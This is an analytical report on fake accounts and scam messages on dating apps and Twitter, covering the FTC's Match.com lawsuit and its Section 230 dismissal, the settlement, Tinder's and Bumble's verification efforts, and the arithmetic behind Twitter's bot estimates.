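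The AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that scammers had built fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. *AI has officially entered the dating scam business* (El Khyat, 2026) describes a network, possibly the same one, whose users bought virtual coins to keep talking to AI-generated personas.

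That is about five people for each persona, compared with roughly 290 men for each of Ashley Madison's host accounts. The ratio might rise if the apps grew, but it suggests that inventing another persona now costs very little. The ratio does not show that established dating services have dismissed their chat workers, because an app built around AI from the start may never have had any.

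## Match.com: subscriptions sold on messages from suspected scammers

Outsiders wrote the messages that sold Match.com subscriptions, whereas Ashley Madison, JDI Dating and NGL wrote their own. In September 2019 the FTC sued Match.com's owner, Dallas-based Match Group, alleging that it had advertised messages from accounts it already suspected of fraud, then sold subscriptions to people who wanted to read them. Match Group also owns Tinder, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish, and the FTC put its share of the online dating market at about 25%, more than twice that of its nearest competitor. No court has decided whether the allegations about these messages are true, because a judge dismissed them in 2022 without a trial.

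### How a scammer's message could sell a subscription

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), anybody could create a Match.com profile for free, but free members could not read the messages they received or see who had "liked" them. Whenever a like or a message arrived, Match automatically emailed the member an advertisement for a subscription. One began "He just emailed you!", continued "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you", and had a button marked "Read his email". In another, Match offered a man 25% off and told him that one woman had shown interest in him that month.

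Meanwhile, Match was checking some of the senders for fraud. People who subscribed to reply before the check had finished could open the scammer's message. If Match had already deleted the account, they saw a notice that the profile was "unavailable". The FTC alleged that Match often did not explain that it had removed the sender for suspected fraud. When people complained, Match told them that it did not send misleading notifications and that the other member "may have temporarily hidden their profile".

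Match protected its paying members better than its free ones. Until mid-2018, when it flagged an account as possibly fraudulent, it held the account's emails to subscribers while it finished its review, but delivered those to free members. In the FTC's example, a flagged user writes to three subscribers and three free members, and only the free members receive the emails, each of them also getting an advertisement.

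A company that cared mainly about this month's income would screen messages this way. A subscriber who meets a scammer may cancel, which costs the company fees it is already collecting. A free member pays nothing yet, so the company has less to lose if he leaves and a subscription to gain if he believes the message. A more innocent explanation is that Match's engineers may have seen no need to hold emails that free members could not open, although the advertisement invited those members to pay to open them.

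Delaying suspected accounts' messages to free members would probably have done little harm to honest senders. Match later confirmed that 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it withheld between June 2016 and early May 2018 were fraudulent, so at most about one in eight was a false alarm. Match also said it caught 85% of improper accounts within four hours. If it cleared innocent accounts about as quickly, their messages to free members would have arrived a few hours late, as their messages to subscribers already did. Match changed the practice more than a year after the FTC first asked it for documents, in March 2017.

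Match may have earned money from the scammers too. Free members could send likes but not emails in their own words, so scammers needed a subscription or a free trial to send such emails. Some presumably paid with stolen cards, which Match said it tried to detect.

### What the figures show

The FTC alleged that between 2013 and mid-2018, as many as 25% to 30% of the people who registered on Match.com each day did so to run scams. Match said it blocked 96% of fake accounts within a day. Both claims can be true, because if 30 of every 100 new accounts are fraudulent and the company removes 96% of those, about one fake remains for every 70 genuine accounts, or less than 2% of the total. But the 96% figure is probably too high, because a company can count only the fakes it eventually finds.

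A fake account can also send many messages in a few hours, so, as at Ashley Madison, the share of accounts that are fake is a poor guide to how often members hear from one. According to the FTC, in some months between 2013 and 2016, more than half of the instant-message conversations and "favorites" that members received came from accounts that Match had identified as fraudulent.

Match's own analysis found that between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions, or nearly 700 a day, within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent communication. In almost the same period, Match delivered to some 2.25 million free members about 4 million messages that it would have held back from subscribers. More than 250,000 of these members, or about 11%, subscribed within 24 hours.

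The smaller number, 250,000, is better evidence of what Match knew, because in those cases it had flagged the sender before it delivered the message. The larger number may include senders whom Match identified as fraudulent only after it had sent the advertisement.

The complaint reproduces a price list that shows a three-month subscription at $23.99 a month. If all 499,691 purchases had been for three months at that price, they would have brought in about $36 million. The actual amount could be lower, because Match also sold single months and offered discounts, or higher, because subscriptions renewed automatically.

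Like Ashley Madison's 80%, these figures do not show how many people would have paid without the fake messages. New members are probably the most likely to subscribe, and scammers may write to them the most. Some people may also have received a genuine message at about the same time. Separating these effects would require knowing how often similar free members subscribed when no scammer had written to them.

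If 8% of similar members would have subscribed over the same number of days without a fake message, the messages would account for about 3 percentage points of the 11%, or some 70,000 subscribers. If only 2% would have subscribed anyway, the messages would account for roughly 200,000. The FTC's complaint doesn't give this rate. Match could have measured it by withholding flagged messages from a random half of its free members for a month. The 24-hour limit also excludes anyone who took two days to decide to subscribe, so the count could understate the effect as well as overstate it.

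Although flawed, Ashley Madison's Canadian chart is better evidence that fake accounts cause sales, because it shows sales with the fakes switched off. Match's 2018 policy change could have allowed a similar comparison, but the complaint includes no sales figures for the months that followed.

The missing comparison matters more for estimating the money involved than for deciding whether Match misled people, because an advertisement can be deceptive even if many of its readers would have bought the product anyway. The FTC alleged that from at least 2013 to mid-2017 Match tracked how many of its advertisements resulted from fraud and how those advertisements affected subscriber numbers.

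### Match's reply

Match (2019) responded on the day of the lawsuit, saying that fraud "is never good for business" and that its goal was to have none. It said that the "vast majority" of the users the FTC called fraudulent were spammers, bots and people using the site for commercial purposes, not romance scammers.

The two sides were partly describing the same accounts in different words, since the FTC's definition of a scam included phishing and the promotion of "dubious or unlawful products". The distinction between scammers and spammers affects how much danger members were in, because a romance scammer can take someone's savings, whereas a spammer may only want a click. It matters much less for the advertisements, because a spammer has no romantic interest in the member either.

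Match also said that it knew of no data to support the claim that more than half of some kinds of message came from fraudulent accounts. It had since removed instant messages and favorites from the site. For email, by then the main way to communicate, it said the fraud rate had been 1% or less since 2013. This low rate does not contradict the FTC's numbers, because 4 million emails would be 1% of 400 million.

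In a separate statement, *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019), Match Group disclosed that the FTC had offered to settle for $60 million in November 2018. It added that the Department of Justice had declined to bring the case and had returned it to the FTC. The department's decision is hard to interpret without its reasons.

Match accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and choosing its data selectively. Those are serious objections that a trial might have settled. But in its two statements that day, Match did not explain the practice that most needed an answer, which was its alleged delivery of suspicious emails to free members while holding them back from subscribers.

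### Why the judge dismissed the claims

The first two of the FTC's five counts concerned the messages. The FTC alleged in Count I that the advertisements were deceptive and in Count II that Match had unfairly exposed new subscribers to fraud. On March 24, 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed both counts under Section 230 "with prejudice", so the FTC could not amend and refile them. At that stage a judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not clear Match of doing what the FTC described.

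Section 230 protects a company that runs an online service when somebody else supplied the content at issue and the lawsuit treats the company as the publisher of that content. Nobody disputed that Match runs an online service. *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the judge's reasoning on the other two conditions. Kinkeade held that the harmful material was the scammer's message, "not the automatically generated advertisement sent by Match". He compared the advertisements to the notifications in *Dyroff*, an earlier case about a social network that emailed users when somebody replied to them, and called such features "content-neutral tools". He also found that the FTC's underlying complaint was Match's failure to screen accounts and warn people about them, and that screening is part of a publisher's job.

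The FTC had tried to avoid this result by focusing its case on Match's advertising. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com* quotes the agency's filing: "The FTC is challenging only Match's own conduct." On this view, Match was responsible for telling a customer that a man was interested in her when it had reason to think otherwise, even though the scammer was responsible for the message itself.

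The FTC relied on *Anthony v. Yahoo*, a 2006 decision in which a federal court in California refused to dismiss Robert Anthony's lawsuit against Yahoo's dating service. Anthony, a customer, alleged that Yahoo had created false profiles to persuade people to join or renew. Section 230 could not protect Yahoo from that claim because the profiles were allegedly its own. Kinkeade saw no similarity, because the FTC had not alleged that Match created any fraudulent accounts, or that it sent advertisements only when the sender was fraudulent. The FTC itself had said that any message from one member to another could trigger an advertisement.

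Anthony's second allegation, however, looks much closer to the one against Match. He said that Yahoo also sent customers the profiles of real people whose subscriptions had expired, as if they were still available. Those people had written their own profiles, but the California court let this claim go ahead too, because the alleged fraud lay in how Yahoo presented the profiles. Match's emails can be described in the same way, as someone else's message inside the company's own misleading announcement. The best reply to this comparison is that Yahoo allegedly picked out profiles it knew were out of date, while Match's system announced every message in the same way.

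The judge's second reason for dismissal was that another part of Section 230 protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. He thought the FTC was attacking one such effort, Match's fraud review, and cited an older ruling that online services cannot screen each of their millions of posts. This is the least persuasive part of the decision, because Match had already screened and flagged these senders. The FTC objected that Match then let their messages through to people who had not paid.

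Goldman called the outcome a "rare and surprisingly bad loss for the FTC". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit told its advertising clients that the ruling might protect some content that marketers create from other people's content. Taken to an extreme, that reading would let a company surround its users' posts with false claims and blame the users. Other courts may not go that far. In *Jones v. Russell*, an Ohio appeals court refused in 2024 to let Match Group use Section 230 to defend its own marketing claims.

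A good argument supports the judge's position. If flagging an account makes a company liable for whatever that account does next, the safest policy is to flag fewer accounts. A dating site that looked for scammers would be collecting evidence against itself, and it could avoid liability by not looking. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that penalty for moderating.

The argument works better for Count II than for Count I. Count II would have made Match liable for delivering messages, which is close to the core of what a publisher does. Match could have complied with Count I without extra screening, either by finishing its review before it sent the advertisement or by wording the advertisement more carefully. A court could have allowed Count I without making anyone responsible for catching every scammer.

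The FTC tried again by adding a subsidiary, Match Group, LLC, as a defendant. Mealey's *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match* (2022) reported that Kinkeade dismissed the same two claims against the subsidiary that August.

### Making fakes and hosting them

Messages from JDI's Virtual Cupids and from scammers on Match could lead to the same sale. JDI, which wrote its own messages, paid $616,165. Match paid nothing on the claims about the scammers' messages, although it allegedly knew that they probably came from fraudsters.

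Falling for a Virtual Cupid cost a member the price of a subscription, but a member who fell for a scammer on Match.com could lose much more on top of that. The FTC received over 21,000 reports of romance scams in 2018, with total losses of $143 million, or about $6,800 per report.

There is some reason to treat the two companies differently in law, because JDI chose to deceive people every time it sent a message, whereas any large dating site will have some scammers whatever it does. But Kinkeade's ruling gives a company that suspects a scammer and advertises his message the same protection as one that fails to spot him. If other courts follow it, a dating business that wants income from fake admirers would be legally safer leaving outsiders to supply them than creating them itself. Meta is also relying on Section 230 in disputes over scam advertisements, which outsiders pay it directly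 to run.

### What the $14 million settled

The other three counts survived, and both sides prepared for trial. In May 2025, Match asked the judge to exclude evidence about the claims he had dismissed, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor. The parties reached an agreement in principle the next month, and in August Match agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

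The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) deals with Match's six-month guarantee, its treatment of customers who disputed a charge, and its cancellation process. It has no rule about messages from suspected scammers or advertisements for those messages.

| Count | Allegation | 2022 ruling | 2025 order |
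|---|---|---|---|
| I | Deceptive "caught his eye" advertisements | Dismissed under Section 230 | No requirement |
| II | Exposing new subscribers to fraud | Dismissed under Section 230 | No requirement |
| III | Hidden conditions on a free six-month renewal | Allowed to continue | Match must disclose the conditions clearly |
| IV | Locking out customers who lost billing disputes | Allowed to continue | Match may not punish customers this way |
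| V | Difficult cancellation | Allowed to continue | Match must provide a simple way to cancel |

The guarantee promised six free months to anyone who did not "meet someone special" in the first six. According to the FTC, customers bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with this guarantee between 2013 and 2016 but received only 32,438 free renewals, or 1.3%. Match's own employees had called the cancellation process "hard to find, tedious, and confusing". Match said in 2019 that it had disclosed the guarantee's terms clearly, and that 84% of subscribers who began to cancel online succeeded within 24 hours.

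In its announcement of the settlement, the FTC named only the guarantee, the lockouts and cancellation. Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) and Morris's *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC* (2025) described the terms correctly, although Morris's headline referred to "misleading ads". Other coverage returned to the more memorable accusations of 2019. Courthouse News retold the story of the "caught his eye" messages, National Law Review repeated an FTC official's remark that Match had "conned people", and Inside Privacy, a legal blog, put the fraudulent communications first in its list of allegations. Readers could easily conclude that Match had paid $14 million for selling subscriptions using scammers' messages, a claim it had defeated three years earlier.

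The payment was also far below what the FTC had wanted. Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers* reports that in 2022 the judge barred the agency from recovering any of the $844 million in losses it had sought. The Supreme Court had decided in 2021 that the FTC could not use one of its main legal powers to get money back for consumers, so Counts I and II might have produced no refunds even if they had survived. The FTC later sought up to about $257 million, according to Match Group's *Note 13—Commitments and Contingencies*, from its annual report for 2025. Match paid 5% of that amount, and less than a quarter of what the FTC had asked for in 2018. It also had to pay its lawyers for almost six years.

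The settlement makes it unlikely that an appeals court will review the Section 230 ruling in this case. It also means the internal emails the two sides had argued about since 2019 never went before a judge at trial. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group Inc* records that Kinkeade had sanctioned Match in January 2025 for handing over sensitive emails late, although he accepted that the mistake was honest.

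### The investors' lawsuit

A week after the FTC sued, a shareholder filed a class action against Match, its chief executive, Amanda Ginsberg, and its chief financial officer, Gary Swidler. The investors argued that fake accounts had made the business look healthier than it was. Section 230 was a much less obvious defense here, because the case concerned the company's own statements to investors.

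*Crutchfield v. Match Grp., Inc.* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, summarises the plaintiffs' allegations, many of which came from unnamed witnesses. A senior finance manager reportedly said that 15% of Match.com's registrations were fraudulent. That is well below the FTC's "as many as" 25% to 30%, but it could be an average, whereas the FTC gave a peak. Another witness estimated that about 20% of Tinder accounts were bots or otherwise fraudulent, and said that Tinder did not subtract them from the membership numbers in its financial reports. The fraud department allegedly had eight people to review hundreds of flagged accounts a day.

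The most revealing allegation is that when Plenty of Fish employees removed fraudulent accounts, the number of paying members fell and the business had to lower its forecasts. Some of the fakes may have been paying customers, or real members may have been subscribing to answer them. Either way, managers who removed fakes effectively would have had to explain worse results. The investors said this was a "point of frustration" for Ginsberg and Swidler.

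Judge Karen Gren Scholer dismissed the investors' case in March 2021, finding that they had not adequately alleged a materially misleading statement or an intent to deceive. She allowed them to refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group Fights Off Investor Suit on Fake Dating Profiles* (2021). They filed a new 164-page complaint, and that November she let it proceed. According to Law Street Media's *Shareholders’ Amended Complaint Survives Dismissal in Match Group Securities Suit*, she planned to revisit the question of intent after the two sides exchanged evidence, and she set a trial for October 2022.

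Match Group reported in its annual report for 2022 that two related shareholder lawsuits ended by agreement in February 2023. In one, a shareholder accused the directors of failing to prevent the problems behind the FTC's case and of trading the company's stock while they knew about them. Match Group does not list the class action among the legal cases in its report for 2025, which suggests that it has ended as well.

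## Tinder and Bumble: what stricter checks cost

The FTC's case against Match.com never established what it would have cost the company to hold back suspected scammers' messages. Match Group's Tinder and its smaller rival Bumble provide better evidence of what stricter checks cost, because both tightened their controls during 2025 and told investors what happened to their users and revenue.

### Tinder's Face Check

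Tinder's Face Check requires new users to record a short video selfie to confirm that they are real people and that their faces match their profile photos. This should stop someone who builds a profile from a stranger's pictures, as Ashley Madison's staff did. It cannot test intentions, so a romance scammer who uses their own face would pass.

Match Group (2025) said on its earnings call that, by November 2025, all new users in California, Canada, Colombia, India, Australia and Southeast Asia had to pass the check. More U.S. states and countries were to follow within months.

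The company said that members' exposure to potential bad actors fell by more than 60% and that reports of bad actors fell by 40%. In a footnote to its results, Match Group (2025) defined bad actors as accounts that behave deceptively or harmfully, including spammers, scammers and bots, and said it measured exposure using a weighted random sample of profile views. This exposure measure is more informative than the share of accounts that are fake.

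The measure still depends on Tinder's ability to spot fakes. On the call, chief executive Spencer Rascoff described it as views of profiles that Tinder "later identified" as bad actors, so a fake that Tinder never catches does not count before or after the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members view 100 fake profiles and Tinder eventually identifies 80. If Face Check keeps out 48 of those 80 but none of the 20 more convincing ones, Tinder will report a 60% reduction when members see only 48% fewer fakes. Tinder has also had less time to identify the newest fakes, which would exaggerate the improvement unless the company corrected for it.

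Match Group (2025) had told investors in August that Tinder was also improving its bot detection. Unless the company compared the Face Check markets with others that had only the new bot detection, some of the 60% may be due to the bot detection rather than Face Check.

Rascoff said the check reduced monthly active users and revenue in the test markets by a "low single digits" percentage, and that the losses shrank over time. He credited continuing adjustments for keeping them that low, so earlier versions of the check probably caused larger losses. Members also seemed to like the result. Tinder's net promoter score, which measures how willing surveyed customers are to recommend a product, rose by about 10 points among men and 5 among women in key markets with the check.

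Losing some of those monthly users may have cost Tinder nothing. Match Group counts any registered user who visits an app during the month and states no exception for fakes, so each scammer it turns away lowers the total. The lost revenue is harder to dismiss. Some honest people probably gave up when Tinder asked for a video, some scammers would have bought subscriptions, and some members would have paid after hearing from a fake. Only the first group is a loss of good customers, but Match Group's figures do not separate the three.

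Tinder took in $491 million directly from users in the third quarter of 2025. If Face Check reduced that by 1% to 3% worldwide, it would cost Match Group about $5 million to $15 million a quarter. The top of that range is slightly more than the $14 million the company paid to settle with the FTC, so the fear of another settlement that size would not have justified the expense. Match Group could afford it, though, because it expected to save about $90 million in 2026 by offering customers payment methods with lower processing fees.

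Match Group also expected "user experience testing" to reduce Tinder's revenue by $14 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, after a loss of about $3 million in the third. The $14 million reflects wider product experiments, not the cost of Face Check, at a time when Tinder was rebuilding its profile recommendation system, among other things.

### Bumble's "quality reset"

Bumble went further than checking new members. After its founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, returned as chief executive in March 2025, the company began what managers called a "quality reset". It removed low-quality members as well as fake ones, and spent much less on marketing to attract new members. "Low-quality" is broader and vaguer than "fake", because it can include real people whom other members do not want to meet.

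Bumble's finance chief, Kevin Cook, warned that the safety work would create "near-term headwinds to revenue and paying user metrics", according to Reportify's *Bumble(BMBL)* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, Bumble reported 16% fewer paying users than a year earlier. Management attributed about 80% of that fall to safety work and reduced marketing together.

That would mean Bumble lost about 13% of its paying users because of the reset, and would have lost only about 3% without it. The 3% figure seems optimistic, because Tinder lost 7% of its paying users in the same quarter, when Face Check was compulsory in only some of its markets. If Bumble would have lost paying users at Tinder's rate anyway, the reset would explain a little over half of the fall.

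Bumble may well have been losing customers faster than Tinder for other reasons. KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal*, a Reuters report from October 2026, quotes an analyst who said that Hinge, another Match Group app, was attracting people looking for serious relationships and that Bumble's niche had "eroded".

Combining safety work with marketing also makes the 80% much less useful as an estimate of the cost of policing, because a company that stops advertising will gain fewer subscribers even if it never removes a fake account.

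| Quarter | Paying users | Change on a year earlier | Change in revenue | Change in revenue per paying user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.6 million | −16.0% | about −10% | +6.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 3.2 million | −21.1% | −14.1% | +8.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 3.2 million | −16.4% | −15.2% | +1.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.1 million | −14% | −15.9% | −2.2% |

Bumble's reset looked like a success in the first quarter of 2026. The company had lost a fifth of its paying users, but each remaining one brought in more money, and Global Dating Insights reported in *Bumble Reports High Q1, But Paying Users Drop 21%* (2026) that net earnings had risen by 165%. Bumble might seem to have been better off without the customers it lost.

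Most of that improvement came from lower marketing spending. The half-year accounts in Bumble's *Total Revenue Decreased 15% to $211 Million* (2026) imply that first-quarter net earnings rose by $32.8 million, to $52.6 million, while sales and marketing costs fell by the same amount, from $59.7 million to $27.0 million. The exact match is a coincidence, because revenue and other costs changed too, but the saving was large enough to account for the whole increase in profit.

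By the second quarter that saving was nearly gone, since Bumble was spending only 9% less on marketing than a year earlier. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and unusual items, fell 23% to $72.9 million. StockStory's *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026) puts the third-quarter figure at $60.6 million, which was 27% less than a year earlier.

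The rise in revenue per paying user did not last either. Removing people who pay little raises the average even if nobody else pays more, but the effect drops out of the annual comparison after a year. Bumble had also raised some prices, KSL reports, which could have increased the average without any change in who was using the app. By the third quarter of 2026, Bumble had fewer paying users and earned an average of $22.14 a month from each, down from $22.64 a year earlier.

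More encouragingly, Bumble's loss of paying users slowed from about 400,000 between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 to about 100,000 over the next two quarters. The slowdown would make sense if the company had mostly finished clearing out its membership. But it could also have happened because Bumble had stopped cutting its marketing, or because it had dropped its rule that women make the first move, a change it hoped would keep more users.

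### Do the checks pay for themselves?

If requiring a selfie costs Tinder a few percent of revenue at first and less later, and members meet far fewer fakes, the requirement looks like a sensible investment that pays back through loyalty. Tinder's 2026 results are compatible with this. Global Dating Insights (2026) reports that Tinder had 4% fewer daily users in the second quarter than a year earlier, its best result in ten quarters. In August, Match Group expected daily users to start growing again "any day now".

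Face Check was only one of many changes, however, and any of the others could have brought people back. Match Group's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) also mention better recommendations and new features such as Double Date, which lets pairs of friends meet other pairs. Tinder had its first full rebrand in nearly a decade, and Match Group said that about half of its marketing spending now went to "lower funnel" channels, or advertising aimed at people close to signing up, up from 30% a year earlier.

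More activity on Tinder has not yet produced more paying customers for Match Group as a whole. StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reports 13.8 million payers across all the group's apps, 5% fewer than a year earlier. The number of payers had also fallen by 5% in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue fell by 2.5%, after growing by 2% in the same quarter of 2025. These totals include apps without Face Check, so they don't show that it failed, but they show no financial gain from it either.

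A less flattering explanation, which fits the timing, is that companies get serious about fakes only when their users are already leaving. StockStory (2025) quotes Match Group saying that Tinder's monthly users fell 9% year over year in both the second and third quarters of 2024, before these Face Check results. Bumble was worth $14 billion when it went public in 2021 and had lost most of that value before it sold itself for $1.3 billion. By October 2026, its quarterly revenue had been falling for nearly two years.

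Hinge is a useful comparison because Match Group owns both it and Tinder. In the third quarter of 2025, Hinge had 17% more paying users than a year earlier and 27% more revenue. Tinder, which was shrinking, already required selfies in several markets, while Match Group planned to begin testing the requirement on Hinge over the following months. There are innocent reasons for this order, since Tinder is much larger and it makes sense to develop a tool on one app before moving it to another. If Match Group makes Face Check compulsory on Hinge while it is still growing quickly, that would be good evidence against the cynical explanation.

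Apps also have a commercial reason to delay stricter checks until growth slows. A growing app can replace the members it disappoints, but once new sign-ups become scarce, each member who leaves over a fake is a bigger loss, so tolerating fakes becomes less profitable. Managers whose numbers are already falling also have less to lose by deleting fakes, and the deletions give them a better explanation for the decline than lack of interest. Bumble's 80% estimate gave its managers such an explanation, which is a reason to treat it with care, though it could still be right.

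The two explanations are compatible, because the first concerns what checks cost and the second concerns when companies choose to pay for them. Tinder's figures moderately support the claim that checks are cheap, but there is much less evidence that they pay for themselves. If they reliably did, growing companies would probably adopt them early, and Tinder and Bumble both acted late. Two companies are too few to prove a pattern, though, and checks may have become cheaper or more necessary as AI made fakes easier to produce.

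### What an outside test would need

Every important figure here comes from a company that wanted investors to believe in its recovery. Demand for dating apps was also falling because younger people were tiring of swiping, regardless of what the companies did about fakes, and this further complicates the comparisons.

A proper test would introduce the check in randomly chosen cities or regions and compare them with the rest. Assigning individual users wouldn't work, because a member without the check still benefits if it keeps scammers away from everybody nearby. Prices, marketing and other features would have to stay the same in both groups. Researchers would follow new members for at least a year to see whether those who met fewer fakes stayed longer and spent more.

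Outsiders would also need a way to count fakes that does not depend on the company's detection system. They could have trained reviewers judge a random sample of profiles without knowing which region each came from, and could try to get test accounts past the selfie check using borrowed photographs or AI-generated video. They would need records of people who abandoned sign-up at the selfie check, and of payments by accounts later found to be fake, to distinguish income lost because the check drove away honest customers from income the company should never have had.

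Tinder's gradual introduction of Face Check already offers a rough version of this. California required the selfie before other U.S. states did, so comparing monthly sign-ups, cancellations and revenue there with those in a few similar states would be much more informative than a worldwide average. Match Group has these numbers and could give them to an independent auditor without publishing them. Bumble's data may become harder to get, because a company that goes private usually no longer has to publish quarterly results.

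## Twitter's 5%: how many accounts were bots, and who could tell

Match Group and Bumble largely decide what outsiders learn about their fake accounts. Twitter lost some of that control in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy it for $44 billion, tried to withdraw over the number of fake accounts, and obtained a court order for part of the data behind the company's estimate. Twitter, Musk and outside researchers gave estimates of the share of fakes that ranged from under 5% to 33%. Much of the disagreement arose because they counted different things.

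### What Twitter claimed

Advertising brought in $4.5 billion of Twitter's roughly $5 billion in revenue in 2021, so investors cared a great deal about the size of its audience. Twitter measured that audience in monetizable daily active users (mDAU), the accounts that logged in on a given day through twitter.com, a Twitter app that could show ads, or a paid Twitter product. mDAU averaged 217 million in the last quarter of 2021.

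In its annual report for that year, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts represented "fewer than 5% of our mDAU", or at most about 10.9 million on an average day. Musk shortened this to 5% of "users" in his tweets, but the estimate left out any account that had not logged in that day and, apparently, any that posted only through outside software. In one of its replies to Musk's counterclaims, reproduced in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), Twitter denied making any claim in its filings about the number of fake accounts on the platform as a whole.

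Twitter's wording also made the claim hard to disprove. The company said it had "applied significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher, so it could defend the statement even if the estimate was wrong, as long as it had made the estimate honestly. Musk complained that the figure had been "less than 5%" in every annual report since the one for 2018. Although investors saw only that ceiling, Twitter replied that its estimate did move from quarter to quarter, always below 5%, and that it had given Musk the numbers back to January 2021.

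### How Twitter made the estimate

On May 16, 2022, Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, explained the method in a series of tweets. Musk replied with a poop emoji.

Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) summarises Agrawal's explanation that Twitter removed more than half a million suspected spam accounts every day and locked others until their owners proved they were real, for example by giving a phone number. Human reviewers then examined a random sample of the remaining accounts. The 5% therefore covers only the fakes that got past Twitter's filters, not all the fakes that people tried to create.

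Musk and Twitter agreed that the sample was about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter. More than one person reviewed each account, and reviewers could see private data as well as public posts. A letter from the Delaware Courts mentions an internal application, "Guano Notes", that showed reviewers information about the accounts.

Private data matters most for telling whether accounts that never post are bots. About 70% of Twitter's monetizable daily active users (mDAU) didn't publicly tweet or like anything, so outsiders had almost nothing to judge them by. Twitter had private records, such as the IP addresses each account connected from.

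Musk thought the sample was absurdly small. According to Twitter's complaint, which legalpdf reprinted in *Musk Tried to Back Out of Twitter Deal by Crying Fake Traffic*, the company told his team in a May 13 meeting about the 9,000 accounts it sampled, and later that day he tweeted that the sample was just 100. In his counterclaims, he pointed out that 100 accounts were less than 0.00005% of daily users.

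That percentage is irrelevant, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population. If *p* is the share of fakes and *n* is the number of accounts sampled, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With 5% fakes and 9,000 accounts, this comes to 0.45 percentage points, so the sample would normally give an answer between about 4.5% and 5.5%. A single day's 100 accounts would have a margin of more than 4 points, which is why Twitter combined a whole quarter. (Techdirt gives the margin as 1%, but that is the worst case, in which half of all accounts are fake.)

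Bad luck in sampling cannot explain a large error. If 10% of mDAU had really been fake, a sample of 9,000 would have contained about 900 fakes, and the chance of drawing fewer than 450 is practically zero. To report under 5%, the reviewers would have had to mistake about half of them for real people.

If Twitter's figure of under 5% was badly wrong, it was almost certainly too low. Reviewers could have missed many fakes, because having several people review each account corrects for one careless reviewer but not for a fake good enough to fool all of them. They could not have mistaken nearly as many real people for fakes. Each such mistake adds to the total, so a result under 5% means they made it with at most about one real account in 20, but it doesn't limit how many fakes they could have missed.

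An auditor could have tested whether reviewers were missing fakes, which a bigger sample would not reveal, by slipping known fakes into their queue. If the reviewers caught 150 out of 200, for example, they would be missing a quarter of the fakes, and a reported 4% would mean a true share of about 5.3%.

### The rival figures

Onur Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. On May 15, 2022, the research company SparkToro published a much higher estimate of 19.42%. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defendant's Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2026), a brief by Musk's lawyers, this was the source of the 20% that Musk cited over the next two days. He added that the true share "could be *much* higher". In his counterclaims that summer, he said that a third of visible accounts might be fake. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic,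 supported Twitter's figure of 5%.

| Estimate | Who made it | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Twitter | mDAU, after removals | False or spam accounts, as judged by human reviewers |
| 9–15% | Varol and colleagues | Active accounts | Bots |
| 19.42% | SparkToro | Visible active accounts | Spam or fake accounts |
| 33% | Musk's experts | Visible accounts, early July 2022 | Accounts that bot-detection software scored above an unstated cut-off |
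| At least 10% | Musk's experts | mDAU | Calculated from the 33% |

SparkToro's figure and Twitter's are closer than they look. Of every 1,000 accounts that count towards mDAU, about 300 do anything publicly visible. If 50 of the 1,000 are fake and all 50 post or like, then 17% of the visible accounts are fake, even though Twitter's 5% is exactly right. By the same arithmetic, SparkToro's 19.42% of visible accounts would be 5.8% of mDAU if every silent account is real. This conversion is rough because SparkToro used its own definition of an active account, but it removes most of the gap.

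At a trial in 2026, a lawyer suggested to Musk that he had been using the wrong denominator. He answered, "I'm using the number that people can experience." That number makes sense for someone who wants to know how often they will meet a bot. But the 5% was an estimate for investors in an advertising business, and advertisers also pay to reach people who only read.

Musk's 33% came from the Firehose, Twitter's stream of public tweets and likes. His experts ran a week of it through Botometer, a free program that gives higher scores to accounts that look more automated. They multiplied 33% by the 30% of mDAU that appeared in the Firehose and got about 10%, which they called a conservative floor because they assumed that every other account was real.

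That assumption was generous to Twitter, but the 33% figure was much weaker. The Firehose included many accounts outside mDAU, so even if a third of its accounts were bots, the share among visible mDAU accounts could be different. Botometer is designed to detect automation, and some automated accounts, such as those that report earthquakes, are useful and broke no rules. In May 2022, Musk's own account scored 4 out of 5 on Botometer, which classed it as a likely bot.

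Twitter also objected that Musk had not said what score made an account a bot, so nobody could check the result. Botometer gives each account a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. In an invented example, 8% of accounts might score above 4, 20% above 3 and 33% above 2. Any of these percentages could be correctly reported from the same data, so a reader who does not know the cut-off cannot tell whether 33% covers only obvious bots or also includes people whose tweets seem slightly automated.

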